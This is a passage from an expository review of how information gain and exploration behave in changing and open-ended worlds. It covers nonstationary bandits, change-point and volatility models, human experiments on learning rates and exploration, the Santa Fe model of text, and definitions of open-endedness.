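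A toss of the second coin gives 0.69 nats of information about that coin, but only about 0.00005 nats about any later coin. The best strategy is to keep tossing the first coin, which earns an average of 99 cents per step. Thompson sampling samples a possible bias for the second coin and tosses that coin whenever the sampled bias is above 99%. This happens about half the time, so it earns at most 75 cents per step on average. If there are many coins like the second one and only 1% of them land heads, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents.

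The researchers' alternative, called predictive sampling, simulates a sequence of future rewards, uses it to estimate each option's current reward, and chooses the option with the highest estimate. If an option changes quickly, its future rewards provide little information about its current one, so the simulated sequence hardly affects the estimate and the agent rarely explores that option. In the two-coin example, the estimate for the second coin always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, so the agent never tosses it. In a world that does not change, predictive sampling behaves exactly like Thompson sampling.

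Liu and colleagues also compare how much information about future rewards becomes available over time. In a fixed world, the total equals the entropy of the unknown reward odds, in line with the entropy bound. In most changing worlds, it grows in proportion to time, so an agent that ignores short-lived information can still keep gaining information. The exceptions are worlds like the one in the last row of the table, where nothing the agent learns will be useful later.

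*Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits* (Song, Russo and Pacchiano, 2026) describes an agent that values information about which options will be best in the future. In one example, the odds change at random at every step, so exploration is pointless. The agent always chooses the option with the higher average and earns 0.35 per step, while Thompson sampling earns 0.325.

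Their second example shows that valuing future information can also lead to more exploration. An agent chooses among six options for 100 steps, and all the rewards change halfway through. In the first half, the sixth option is never the best, but its average reward reveals which option will be best in the second half. An agent that seeks information only about the current best option has no reason to study the sixth. Song and colleagues' agent does study it, so it is slower to find the best option at first but finds the new best option almost immediately after the change.

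The agent in this example knows in advance when the change will come and what the sixth option's reward means. Predictive sampling and the Kalman filter also assume the agent knows how its world changes, but a real agent would usually have to learn this.

### Keeping up with the best option

To earn reward in a changing world, an agent only needs to know which option is best. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*, Min and Russo (2023) relate an agent's regret to how unpredictably the best option changes. Regret is the reward the agent loses by not always choosing the best option. They measure the unpredictability by the entropy rate, which is the entropy of the sequence of best options divided by the number of steps.

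1. Define Γ as the highest value, over all steps, of the squared expected regret divided by the information gain about the current best option. A low Γ means that the agent learns a lot whenever it makes costly choices.
2. By the chain rule, the total gain about the best options cannot exceed the entropy of their whole sequence.
3. Averaging over time then gives

$$\text{regret per step} \le \sqrt{\Gamma \times \text{entropy rate}}$$

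For Thompson sampling with *K* options, Γ is at most 2*Kσ*², where *σ* measures the spread of the rewards. The entropy rate tends to zero in a fixed world, and so does the regret per step, but in a changing world the entropy rate can stay positive, and then both the regret per step and the need for information may persist.

Min and Russo illustrate this with two options whose rewards rise and fall together, as sales of two products might with the seasons. Each option's reward also varies independently and more slowly, on a timescale of 50 steps compared with 10 for the shared swings. Both rewards look erratic, but in a sample run of 1,000 steps the best option changed only five times. The shared swings had almost no effect on the agents' performance in simulations.

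By their formulas, the best option in this example changes about every 157 steps on average, and its entropy rate is at most 0.039 nats per step. In the long run, an agent therefore can't gain more than an average of 0.039 nats per step about which option is best. An agent that valued all information about the rewards equally would gain more, but much of the extra would be about reward changes that don't affect its choice.

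A second example uses data from a news website that chose which article to recommend from a pool of up to 25. Articles stayed in the pool for 17.9 hours on average. With 25 articles, a new one arrives about every 43 minutes, and the website has to find out how popular it is. But a new article is rarely the best, so the best article changes only about every 10 hours, according to Min and Russo's formula.

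Changes that follow a known timetable add nothing to the entropy rate. If the best option depends only on the hour of the day, and the agent knows which option is best at each hour, the agent has nothing to learn even if the best option changes every hour.

The bound is close to the best possible for some problems. Min and Russo construct a case in which the best option changes every *τ* steps on average, and every agent's regret per step is at least a constant times *σ*√(*K*/*τ*). If the best option changes four times as often, this minimum doubles.

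#### Settling for good enough

When the world changes too fast to follow, Min and Russo suggest that the agent aim for an easier target. It could try to match the best sequence of choices that switches only a few times, or keep an option until it becomes clearly worse than the best one. These targets have a lower entropy rate, so the agent needs less information to track them.

Even an agent with modest goals may have to keep exploring. In *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026) consider an agent that needs only an option whose average reward is above a fixed threshold. In a fixed world where such an option exists, the agent can keep its total shortfall below a constant, however long it runs. If the rewards may change even once at an unknown time, the lowest total shortfall any agent can guarantee grows like the logarithm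 of the number of steps. Part of this shortfall comes from checking whether the rewards have changed.

The total shortfall can again stay below a constant if one option is always good enough and no good option ever becomes bad. Otherwise, the shortfall depends on how often changes occur. With a fixed number of changes, the average shortfall per step still tends to zero. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the guaranteed limit on the total shortfall grows in proportion to time.

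## Learning how the world changes

An agent that does not know how its world changes has to learn this from the same observations it uses to track the world's current state. The two tasks yield information at very different rates.

### The law and the current state

Suppose a lamp is either red or green, and at each step it changes colour with a probability of 10%. An agent sees the lamp at every step but starts out thinking all switching probabilities equally likely. The chain rule splits what it learns into two parts:

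$$I(\text{law, states}; O) = I(\text{law}; O) + I(\text{states}; O \mid \text{law})$$

The law here is one number, the probability that the lamp switches at each step. The agent sees at each step whether the lamp has switched, so it learns this number as it would learn a coin's bias, and its gain about the law fades in the same way. The second part, the gain about the lamp's colour, does not fade. Even an agent that knows the probability is exactly 10% gains 0.33 nats on average from each look, because it cannot know in advance whether the lamp has just switched. Over a million steps, the agent gains about 6.5 nats about the law and 325,000 about the colours.

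The entropy bound applies only to the first part. In Inq's theory, Cohen and colleagues define an environment as a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation from everything that has happened so far. A lamp whose colour switches 10% of the time is therefore a single hypothesis with a short program, no matter how many times it switches. Inq's total information gain about which environment it is in stays finite, and its exploration becomes rare, even in a world that never stops changing. Inq may still look at the lamp without being curious if its reward depends on the colour, because looking can be part of the plan with the highest expected reward.

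The usual terminology obscures this distinction. Min and Russo point out that researchers call a bandit problem nonstationary when its state changes, even though the state may follow a process that is mathematically stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same over time. They also suggest that knowledge of the law could come from earlier problems. For example, a company that has run thousands of tests comparing two versions of a web page could use them to estimate how fast the difference between versions usually drifts, and begin the next test with that estimate.

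### Inferring the rate of change

Some worlds stay the same for a while and then change suddenly. A change-point model handles these by keeping a probability for every possible time since the last change. At each step it does the following.

1. It gives a small probability, the hazard rate, to a change having just happened. Otherwise the current run gets one step longer.
2. For each possible run length, it predicts the next observation from the data since that run began.
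3. It uses Bayes' rule to favour the run lengths that predicted well.

After a real change, the short runs predict better and come to hold most of the probability. They contain few data, so the agent's expected information gain rises sharply. If an agent has flipped a coin 100 times and then concludes that someone has swapped it, the expected gain from the next flip rises from 0.005 nats to as much as 0.193.

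The hazard rate determines how much evidence this takes. Suppose one of two colours, blue or green, wins 80% of the time, and the odds sometimes reverse. An agent is sure that blue was the favourite a moment ago. If it expects a reversal about every 35 trials, it changes its mind after three green results in a row, but if it expects one every 1,000 trials, it needs five.

An agent can also learn the hazard rate, but slowly, because it learns mainly from the changes themselves, which may be rare. Learning the speed of a gradual drift can take even longer. An agent that could read the drifting room temperature without error would need about 50 readings to estimate the drift variance to within roughly 20%. With the measurement noise assumed earlier, it needs about 2,000. Curiosity about the law therefore still fades despite the noise, but later.

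#### When the rate of change also changes

The speed of change, which psychologists call volatility, can itself change. *A simple model for learning in volatile environments* (Piray and Daw, 2020) extends the Kalman filter to this case. Like the ordinary filter, the volatile Kalman filter corrects its estimate of the quantity after each prediction error, and it also corrects its estimate of the volatility by a second rule of the same kind. The hierarchical Gaussian filter, which Christoph Mathys and colleagues introduced in 2011, stacks several random walks, each of which sets the typical step size of the one below.

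If volatility keeps drifting, an agent can keep gaining information about it, just as it can about the temperature. But the random walk at the top level has a fixed step size, and information gain about that number fades. Adding another level would let that step size drift too, but the new level would have a fixed number of its own. In any model with finitely many levels, the law is whatever stays fixed at the top, and everything below it is a changing state.

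### Mistaking noise for change

Unexpected readings can come from drift or from noise. An agent should give a new reading more weight if the world has probably changed and less if the reading is probably wrong. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation*, argue that an agent has to infer volatility and noise together because either can explain the same surprises.

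The order of the readings makes this possible. If drift adds variance *q* per step and each reading has error variance *r*, the change from one reading to the next has variance *q* + 2*r*, and two successive changes have covariance −*r*. The covariance is negative because a reading that is too high through error produces a rise and then a fall, while a real rise tends to last. With *q* = 0.01 and *r* = 1, successive changes have a correlation of almost −0.5. With *q* = 2.01 and no noise, the changes have the same variance but a correlation of zero.

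*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* simulates what happens over runs of 200 trials when a learner lacks one of the two explanations, volatility or noise. The intact model learned faster when volatility was high and more slowly when noise was high. A model that could not represent noise learned faster when noise was high, because it treated the noise as change.

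A mistaken belief about how the world changes can keep an agent curious for no good reason. Suppose the room temperature is constant but the agent is certain that it drifts with *q* = 0.01. The agent will expect to gain 0.05 nats from every measurement forever, because its expected gain depends only on the variances it assumes. If it also learned *q*, its estimate of *q* would shrink towards zero, and so would its expected gain.

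### Regimes that come back

A hidden Markov model describes a world that switches between a limited number of regimes with fixed probabilities, while the agent sees only noisy consequences of the current regime. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* fits a two-regime version to people's choices between two coloured boxes, where the hidden regime is which box currently pays more often. The agent soon knows both regimes and then only has to work out which one it is in.

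The infinite hidden Markov model, which Matthew Beal, Zoubin Ghahramani and Carl Rasmussen developed in the early 2000s, combines change with growth. It sets no limit on the number of regimes and uses two layers of the Chinese restaurant process to predict what comes next. A new regime appears only if two events occur. First, the current regime must make a kind of transition that the agent hasn't yet recorded for it, which has probability *α*/(*α* + *n*) after *n* transitions from that regime. Then that transition must lead to a new regime, which has probability *γ*/(*γ* + *M*), where *M* is the number of times the first event has already occurred in any regime. Both probabilities fall as the agent gains experience.

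A simpler version with one layer gives a rough upper limit for the numbers. Suppose the regime changes about every 100 steps, each change picks the next regime by a Chinese restaurant process with *α* = 1, and each regime is a coin with its own bias. After a million steps, the agent has seen about 10,000 changes but only about ten regimes. The chance that the next change brings a new regime is 1 in 10,001, so the agent can expect to wait about another million steps for one. Its information gain about the coins' biases has fallen to about 0.000005 nats per step.

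The agent continues to gain information about the current regime. Noticing when a change happens can give up to 0.056 nats per step, and identifying which of ten regimes has begun adds at most 0.023. But recognizing a known regime is faster than learning a new one. If the agent knows that the current coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, three more heads than tails put the odds at 64 to 1 in favor of 80%. Estimating a bias of 80% from scratch, to within about five percentage points, takes 60 flips or more.

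#### What it would take to keep learning laws

An agent can keep learning new rules at a steady rate only if new regimes keep arriving at a steady rate and most changes are not returns to old ones. Each new regime also has to contain a pattern and last long enough for the agent to learn it. The table shows a world in which the coin is replaced at regular, known intervals, and each new coin's bias is equally likely to take any value.

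| Flips before a new coin arrives | Gain about the coins' biases (nats per flip) | Improvement in prediction from earlier flips of the same coin (nats per flip) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.108 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 0.174 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.190 |

The two columns always add up to 0.193. An agent whose coin changes on every flip gains the most information but can use none of it. If each coin lasts for 1,000 flips, the agent predicts almost as well as if it knew the bias, but most of the time it has little left to be curious about. The gain persists in every row, but whether it counts as learning new laws depends partly on how we describe the world. All the coins come from one fixed distribution, so an agent can treat that distribution as the law and each bias as a passing state, in which case the entropy bound holds again.

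### How fast people learn when the world changes

Experiments on volatility measure a person's learning rate, which is the fraction of each prediction error that the person adds to the estimate. In a Kalman filter this fraction, *k*, has a direct link to information gain:

$$\text{gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{1-k}$$

An ideal learner's learning rate and information gain fall towards zero in a fixed world, but settle at positive levels in a world that drifts steadily. A learning rate that stays above zero is therefore a sign that a person still treats the world as something to learn about.

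Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, asked 18 people to choose repeatedly between blue and green. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80% blue and 80% green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants had the volatile phase first. The researchers compared the participants with a Bayesian learner that estimated the odds, their volatility, and how stable that volatility was.

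After the 120 stable trials, this learner was confident that the odds were 75% and stable, and that they were unlikely to start changing. It was undecided for about 15 trials after the first reversal. After 25 more trials, it was confident of the new odds but still treated another change as possible, so it would react faster the next time.

People also gave new outcomes more weight in the volatile phase, and their average learning rates were within one standard error of the Bayesian learner's. The Bayesian learner predicted their choices with a log likelihood of −1432, compared with −1478 for a model in which the researchers fitted two learning rates to each person. A second Bayesian model that allowed for jumps scored −1435, so the choices hardly distinguish between the two accounts of change. The experiment does not test exploration, because every outcome revealed the correct colour, whichever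 one the person had chosen.

Later results are mixed. In *Navigating a varying reward environment in childhood and adolescence*, 121 young people who had a stable phase before a volatile one showed average learning rates of 0.61 in the first and 0.71 in the second. Taken at face value, 0.61 is far too high for a stable world, where the rate should fall steadily, so these participants seem to have expected change in both phases. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, 70 people learned faster when volatility was high, but noise had no clear overall effect, although an ideal learner would learn more slowly when noise was high.

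Other tasks gave the opposite result. In *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults learned more slowly in the volatile version of a foraging game, though they also made their choices more random, which was also useful there. *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* found that people learning how much effort to exert learned more slowly under both volatility and noise. The result also depends on the method of analysis. When *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning* averaged learning rates estimated trial by trial, the difference between stable and volatile phases disappeared (*p* = 0.92). One possible reason it gives is that the two phases differed in length in the design of Behrens and colleagues. The evidence that people respond to volatility looks fairly strong,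 but it does not seem to establish a general rule that they learn faster.

### Whether people keep exploring

In a restless bandit, payoffs change over time and people see only the outcome of the option they choose, so they have a reason to go back and check the others. Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, gave participants 200 choices among four options with drifting payoffs. According to Speekenbrink Lab's *Modeling reinforcement learning (Part I)* (2019), the drift per step and the noise both had a variance of 16. With these values, an ideal learner that keeps choosing the same option gains 0.48 nats of information per choice indefinitely, and it gains 1.23 nats when it chooses an option it has ignored for ten trials.

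Many participants chose as if they were weighing the probability that each option was currently the best, much as Thompson sampling does. Someone who chooses this way keeps exploring as long as drift renews the uncertainty. But this conclusion rests on which model fitted best, and people can keep switching for simpler reasons. Ferguson, Fyshe and colleagues (2023), in *Humans Adopt Different Exploration Strategies Depending on the Environment*, had 30 people make 400 choices in a similar task. A rule of staying after a good outcome and leaving after a poor one fitted best for 20 of them, and a Kalman filter with Thompson sampling fitted best for only five. The simple rule keeps producing switches in a drifting world even though it ignores uncertainty.

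#### The leapfrog task

In *The Nature of Belief-Directed Exploratory Choice in Human Decision-Making*, Knox, Otto and colleagues (2012) designed a task that separates these explanations better. Two options alternate as the better one, and a person who keeps choosing one cannot see whether the other has overtaken it. They found that people become less sure of the favourite as time passes, even when they see nothing change. But people did not seem to plan for information, and instead chose whichever option they believed would pay more on that trial.

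In *Exploratory Decision-Making as a Function of Lifelong Experience, Not Cognitive Decline* (2016), Blanco, Love and colleagues gave the same task to 58 younger and 52 older adults. On each of 200 trials, the worse option had a 7.5% chance of gaining 20 points, which would put it 10 points ahead. Both groups tried the apparently worse option on about 17% of trials. Fifty of the younger adults and 35 of the older ones became more likely to try it the longer they had gone without exploring, as we would expect if their uncertainty was building up again.

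It is hard to infer curiosity from such a rate. If the favourite's payoff has stayed the same for *n* trials, the odds that the other option has overtaken it are *n* × 0.075/0.925. These odds first exceed 1 at the 13th trial, so a person who knew the true rate of change and cared only about the next payoff would explore on at most 8% of trials. People actually explored on 17%, which could mean that they valued information, but could also mean that they thought changes were about twice as common as they were. A person who believed the rate of change was 15% would explore about every six trials.

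When Knox and colleagues added random choices to their model of a person who does not plan, the model picked the better option nearly as often as an ideal planner. In *Planning for uncertainty*, a commentary on the original study, Yu (2012) recommends asking participants how often they think the options change.

People can keep exploring a world that stays the same because they believe it changes. In the observe-or-bet task, a person can either watch an outcome without earning anything or bet on it without seeing the result. *Human Belief State-Based Exploration and Exploitation* describes an early experiment in which Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards found that people chose to watch more often if they wrongly believed that the odds reversed over time. The paper's own experiment used a task with real reversals. As people became more certain of the current state, the prospect of information influenced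 their choices less, but each new reversal could make them uncertain again.

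## Unchanging worlds with endlessly many facts

A world that never changes can also supply new facts at a steady rate, if it holds enough of them. Suppose an agent has an endless row of slot machines. Each machine pays out with its own fixed probability, and the agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first pull of any machine gives 0.193 nats of information about its payout probability, and the second gives 0.137. An agent that wants only information will therefore pull a new machine every time and gain 0.193 nats per step for as long as it runs.

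Nothing in this world changes, and the agent's model does not grow, because its prior covers every machine from the start. The entropy bound sets no limit, since infinitely many independent unknowns have infinite entropy. An agent whose coin changes on every flip also gains 0.193 nats per step, but what it learns is out of date by the next flip. Here the agent can return to any machine it has tried and use what it learned.

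The gain persists because there are infinitely many machines, all equally uncertain and independent of each other. With only a million machines, the gain would last a million steps, and then the agent would have to return to machines it already knew something about. A smooth function on a bounded region also has infinitely many unknown values, but they are not independent, so the gain fades.

### A reader who cannot choose

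The agent also has to be free to pick what it learns about next. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, describes a simple model of text, the Santa Fe process, that shows what happens when it is not. The world consists of an endless list of yes-or-no facts, *Z*₁, *Z*₂ and so on, and a fair coin flip settles each of them once and for all. A text is a sequence of statements about these facts:

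$$X_t = (K_t, Z_{K_t})$$

Here statement *t* mentions fact number *K_t*, and the second entry is the answer. Dębowski calls the list of facts the knowledge and the sequence of numbers the narration. A text may mention fact 17 many times, but it always gives the same answer.

In the simplest version, the narration picks facts at random, with frequencies that fall as a power:

$$P(K_t = k) \propto k^{-\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

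This is a form of Zipf's law, which linguists first observed in the frequencies of words. The first mention of a fact gives the reader 0.69 nats of information, and later mentions give none. Because rare facts take a long time to come up, the number of facts the reader has learned after *t* statements grows like *t* to the power 1/*α*. *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* (2017) proves that the growth has this exponent with probability one.

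With *α* = 2, the facts have the same frequencies as the beetle species on the island with endless rare species, so the earlier numbers also apply here. The table compares this case with *α* = 1.25, where the exponent is 0.8.

| Statements read | Facts learned, *α* = 2 | Gain from the next statement (nats) | Facts learned, *α* = 1.25 | Gain from the next statement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 138 | 0.0048 | 2,150 | 0.12 |
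| 1,000,000 | 1,380 | 0.00048 | 85,500 | 0.047 |
| 100,000,000 | 13,800 | 0.000048 | 3.4 million | 0.019 |

As on the island, the gain fades although the supply of facts never ends. An agent that could look up any fact it liked would gain 0.69 nats with every question, or 693,000 nats after a million questions. With the same list of facts, the reader with *α* = 2 would gain about 960 nats from a million statements. Each statement also brings the reader 1.64 nats of surprise about which fact comes up next, but this is only noise to someone who knows the frequencies.

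Dębowski's more general theorem requires only that each fact keep some minimum uncertainty for a reader who knows all the earlier facts on the list, so the facts need not be fair coin flips. Without such a condition, new information could run out, because a reader who had learned enough facts might be able to work out the rest.

### Hilberg's conjecture about language

Dębowski connects the Santa Fe process with an old question about real text. Around 1950 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of an English passage, and found that their uncertainty fell as they saw more of the preceding text, up to about 100 letters. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg reinterpreted these results and argued that a text's total entropy grows like the square root of its length. If so, the entropy per letter would tend to zero, and a reader of a long enough text could predict nearly every letter.

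Researchers now mostly study a weaker version, which *L²M* (2025) calls the relaxed Hilberg conjecture. In this version, the mutual information between the two halves of a text grows as a power of the text's length, but each letter can keep some noise. If true, the conjecture would put language in the power-law class of predictive information.

The Santa Fe process satisfies the weaker version because neighbouring blocks of text mention some of the same facts. With *α* = 2, two neighbouring blocks of a million statements each have about 810 facts in common, which gives them 560 nats of mutual information. Blocks 100 times longer have ten times as much mutual information.

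The evidence that real text follows a power law is fairly good, but estimates of the exponent vary. Hilberg based his figure of 0.5 on passages of at most 100 letters. Dębowski reports an estimate of about 0.8, with little difference between languages, from a compression program run on collections of up to billions of words. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, used large language models. They measured how well a model predicted a short stretch of a long document from the text just before it, then doubled the amount of preceding text. Every doubling they measured improved the prediction, by an amount that shrank as a power of the length of the preceding text. They caution that this improvement is a proxy for the mutual information and may not equal it. The earlier estimates they review include exponents between 0.57 and 0.76 from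 a study with language models, and about 0.94 from one with a different compression method.

A power law in text could arise even if the text does not describe an endless stock of fixed facts. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) discusses versions of the Santa Fe process whose facts slowly change, which still obey Hilberg's law if the changes are rare enough. Dębowski also points out that the law might come from the arbitrary shapes of words. Nobody can predict the spelling of a word they have never seen, and the number of different words in a text also grows roughly as a power of its length. He presents the Santa Fe process as a mathematical abstraction, not a literal model of language.

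Language model training provides a rough check on the link. If the exponent for text is 0.8, the part of a model's prediction error that more data could remove should be proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.2, so ten times as much data would leave 63% of it. Early experiments by Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of −0.095, which would leave 80%. Dębowski notes that the two exponents come from collections of very different sizes and measured values vary widely between experiments.

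### How much of the information is useful

An agent that wants money from the endless row of slot machines needs little of what it could learn. The best of *n* machines pays out with an average probability of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% for 99 machines and 99.9% for 999. An agent that pulls a million different machines once each gains 193,000 nats of information, but singling out one machine among a million takes at most ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats.

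Zhu and Van Roy measure useful information by what they call the bit-equivalent. The bit-equivalent of an average reward *ρ* is the least information about the world that an agent's choice must contain for the agent to earn *ρ*:

$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\,\ge\,\rho} I(\theta; A)$$

Here *θ* stands for the unknown facts, *A* for the agent's choice and *r̄* for the average reward of that choice. Suppose one of two machines always pays a dollar and the other never does. An agent needs no information to earn 50 cents on average, because it can pick at random. It needs 0.13 nats of information to earn 75 cents on average and 0.69 nats to earn a dollar every time.

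They call a world open-ended if some agent can keep raising its reward so that the bit-equivalent, averaged over the first *T* steps, grows in proportion to *T*. The total information an agent gains is at least as large as this average, so a world where the total grows more slowly than *T* cannot be open-ended. The table shows that a world can also fail to be open-ended when the total grows as fast as *T*.

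| World | Total information available in *T* steps | Average bit-equivalent | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* machines, Gaussian noise | Grows like *K* ln *T* | At most ln *K* | No |
| *K* machines, no noise | Can be infinite | At most ln *K* | No |
| Reward depends linearly on *d* unknown numbers, Gaussian noise | Grows like *d* ln *T* | No faster than *d* ln *T* | No |
| Gaussian process on a bounded region | Grows more slowly than *T* | Grows more slowly than *T* | No |
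| Infinitely many independent machines | Can grow in proportion to *T* | At most ln *T* | No |
| Insatiable linear bandit | Grows at least in proportion to *T* | Grows in proportion to *T* | Yes |

The limit of ln *K* holds because a choice among *K* machines contains at most ln *K* nats of information, whatever the agent knows. For infinitely many machines, the proof uses the facts that an agent has tried at most *T* of them after *T* steps and that all untried machines look alike. The agent can do no better than the best of *T* machines, and identifying it takes at most ln *T* nats. An agent can therefore have persistent gain in a world where hardly any of it helps the agent earn more.

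#### When one observation gives infinite information

The second row of the table shows how information gain can be a misleading measure. Suppose each of ten machines always pays the same amount, which could be any number between 0 and 1. A single pull reveals a machine's amount exactly, to infinitely many decimal places, so the information gain is infinite. Yet the agent needs at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to choose the best machine.

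A real agent would read the amount with limited precision. A pull gives 6.9 nats if the agent can read three decimal places and 13.8 if it can read six, though the extra digits will rarely change which machine it prefers. The size of the gain in such cases reflects the precision of the agent's instruments more than the value of what it learns. An agent that trades nats against preferences at a fixed rate would become twice as eager to pull the lever if its display showed six decimal places instead of three.

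### A world where every new fact can pay

In the last world in the table, the insatiable linear bandit, an agent faces an endless row of switches. Each switch has a fixed value, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At every step the agent turns on any finite set of switches and receives the sum of their values plus noise, without seeing the individual values.

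Turning on a switch at random lowers the reward by 1 per step on average, but about 16% of the switches have a positive value, and an agent that knows which ones can leave only those on. Each switch whose value the agent knows therefore adds 0.083 per step on average, so knowing 1,200 of them adds about 100. A second good switch raises the reward as much as the first, unlike a second good slot machine, which is useless because the agent can pull only one lever at a time.

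Zhu and Van Roy prove that every unit of average reward requires at least 2 nats of information about the switches. Knowing which switches are positive is enough, and this takes about 5.3 nats per unit. A reward of 100 per step therefore requires at least 200 nats, and about 530 are enough. The agent can always gain more information, because if the noise has a variance of 1, testing a new switch gives 0.35 nats however many it has tested before.

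#### Why the agent has to widen its view gradually

Thompson sampling fails here because it samples a value for every switch, including the infinitely many that the agent has never tried. About 16% of those values are positive, so the agent would have to turn on infinitely many switches, which is not a possible action.

Limiting the method to the first *M* switches makes the action possible but can lead to very large losses. The sampled values of untried switches are unrelated to their real values, so the agent still loses an average of 1 for each one it turns on. Its expected loss on the first step is about 159 with 1,000 untried switches and about 1,590 with 10,000.

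A small fixed *M* avoids these losses but limits what the agent can use. With 100 switches, the bit-equivalent never exceeds 69 nats, and even an agent with perfect knowledge earns an average reward of only 8.3 per step.

The solution is to let *M* grow as the agent learns. Zhu and Van Roy divide time into stages, each twice as long as the one before, and set *M* in proportion to the length of the stage. The agent then has enough time to learn the switches in view before more appear. Its reward per step and the bit-equivalent both grow in proportion to time, and Zhu and Van Roy prove that no agent can achieve a faster rate. The constants in the proof are very conservative. They allow about one switch for every 18,000 steps in a stage, although a practical agent could probably go much faster. The designer must also choose the schedule, which Zhu and Van Roy name as a weakness.

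#### Open-ended worlds with little left to win

A world can count as open-ended even if its rewards are bounded. In one variant, the reward is an S-shaped function of the sum of the switches and stays between 0 and 1. Zhu and Van Roy consider an agent that tries one new switch at each step, without noise, and keeps the good ones on. By their formulas, its expected reward is within 0.00004 of the maximum after 200 steps. The world is still open-ended because getting closer to 1 always requires more information. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises their lower bound on the bit-equivalent by 4.6 nats, as does going from 0.999 to 0.9999. The definition is based on how much information an improvement requires and does not consider whether the improvement is worth having.

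*Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes an unchanging world at the other extreme. In its motivating example, a student earns more money for reciting more digits of π but pays a penalty for a wrong digit. In the formal version, the agent has to discover an endless list of whole numbers, each with an average of 4. It earns 2^*k* for reciting the first *k* numbers correctly and loses 2^(*k*−1) if it makes a mistake in a list of that length.

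If the agent tries 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, each guess at the next number has a 1 in 4 chance of being right and gives 0.56 nats of information, no matter how much of the list the agent already knows. But an agent that can already earn 2^*k* loses a quarter of that amount on average with each guess, so an agent that only explores keeps losing money. An agent that stops exploring gives up the chance to double its income again. Arumugam and colleagues prove that neither behaviour is optimal, and conjecture that with these numbers the best agent over a long horizon explores about half the time.

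With bounded rewards and discounting, an optimal agent can stop exploring for good. If its best choice today is to repeat what it already knows, it learns nothing new, so the same choice is best tomorrow. This argument can fail when rewards have no upper limit.

### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness differently, relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of things, such as designs or scientific papers. The system is open-ended for that observer if the series is both novel and learnable. Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items.

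- The series is novel if, for any *t* and any later item *T*, there is an even later item *T′* with *ℓ*(*t*, *T′*) > *ℓ*(*t*, *T*).
- The series is learnable if seeing more items always improves the prediction of a later one, so that *ℓ*(*t′*, *T*) < *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*.

A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer knows the statistics of the noise, all later pictures are equally hard to predict. A television that someone keeps switching to new random patterns fails the second condition, because earlier patterns do not help to predict the next. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs would not qualify for a mouse, which could not learn from them, or for a sufficiently advanced alien, which would find nothing new in them.

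Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns to solve 25 billion task variants in a simulated three-dimensional world. Its new abilities stopped surprising observers after about a month of training. Another example is a person who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles and can keep learning only until their memory is full.

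The definition gives different results from a count of nats in this section's worlds. An observer who sees only the first pull of each slot machine sees what look like fair coin flips, which are neither novel nor learnable, although the agent pulling the levers gains 0.193 nats each time. A Santa Fe text is learnable forever, because reading more always makes the reader more likely to know the next fact. But it is not novel, because for a reader who stops at any point, all later statements are equally hard to predict on average.

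The drifting room temperature, however, meets both conditions. With the drift and noise assumed earlier, an observer's expected squared error is 1.1 for the next reading and 2.1 for the reading 100 steps ahead, and it keeps growing for readings further ahead. More recent readings always improve the prediction. By the formal definition, a thermometer in such a room is open-ended, although the observer never gets better at tracking the temperature.

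Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour for ever without learning anything that improves its performance. Their definition avoids this but covers only bandits, and they leave changing worlds to future work. Anyone extending it would have to decide whether to count information that an agent needs just to keep its current reward, as it might in a drifting world.

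### People and agents in an open world

Crafter is a video game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare how people and artificial agents explore when nobody gives them a goal. Unlike the worlds above, Crafter has a fixed list of achievements, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and some of them depend on others. When a player dies, the game starts again on a new map.

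Twenty-four adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played for up to 20 minutes. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300. The researchers also trained several kinds of agents for a million steps each. They rewarded one kind for reaching unfamiliar situations, which is meant to encourage information gain, and another for visiting a wide variety of situations. They rewarded a third for the achievements themselves.

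The researchers then scored everyone on three quantities.

- **Entropy** measures how varied the situations were that the player reached.
- **Information gain** depends on how often the player had tried each action in each situation. After *N* tries the total is ln(1 + *N*), so the first try adds 0.69, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10.
- **Empowerment** is the largest possible mutual information between an action and the situation that follows. It is high when the player has many actions with different and predictable results.

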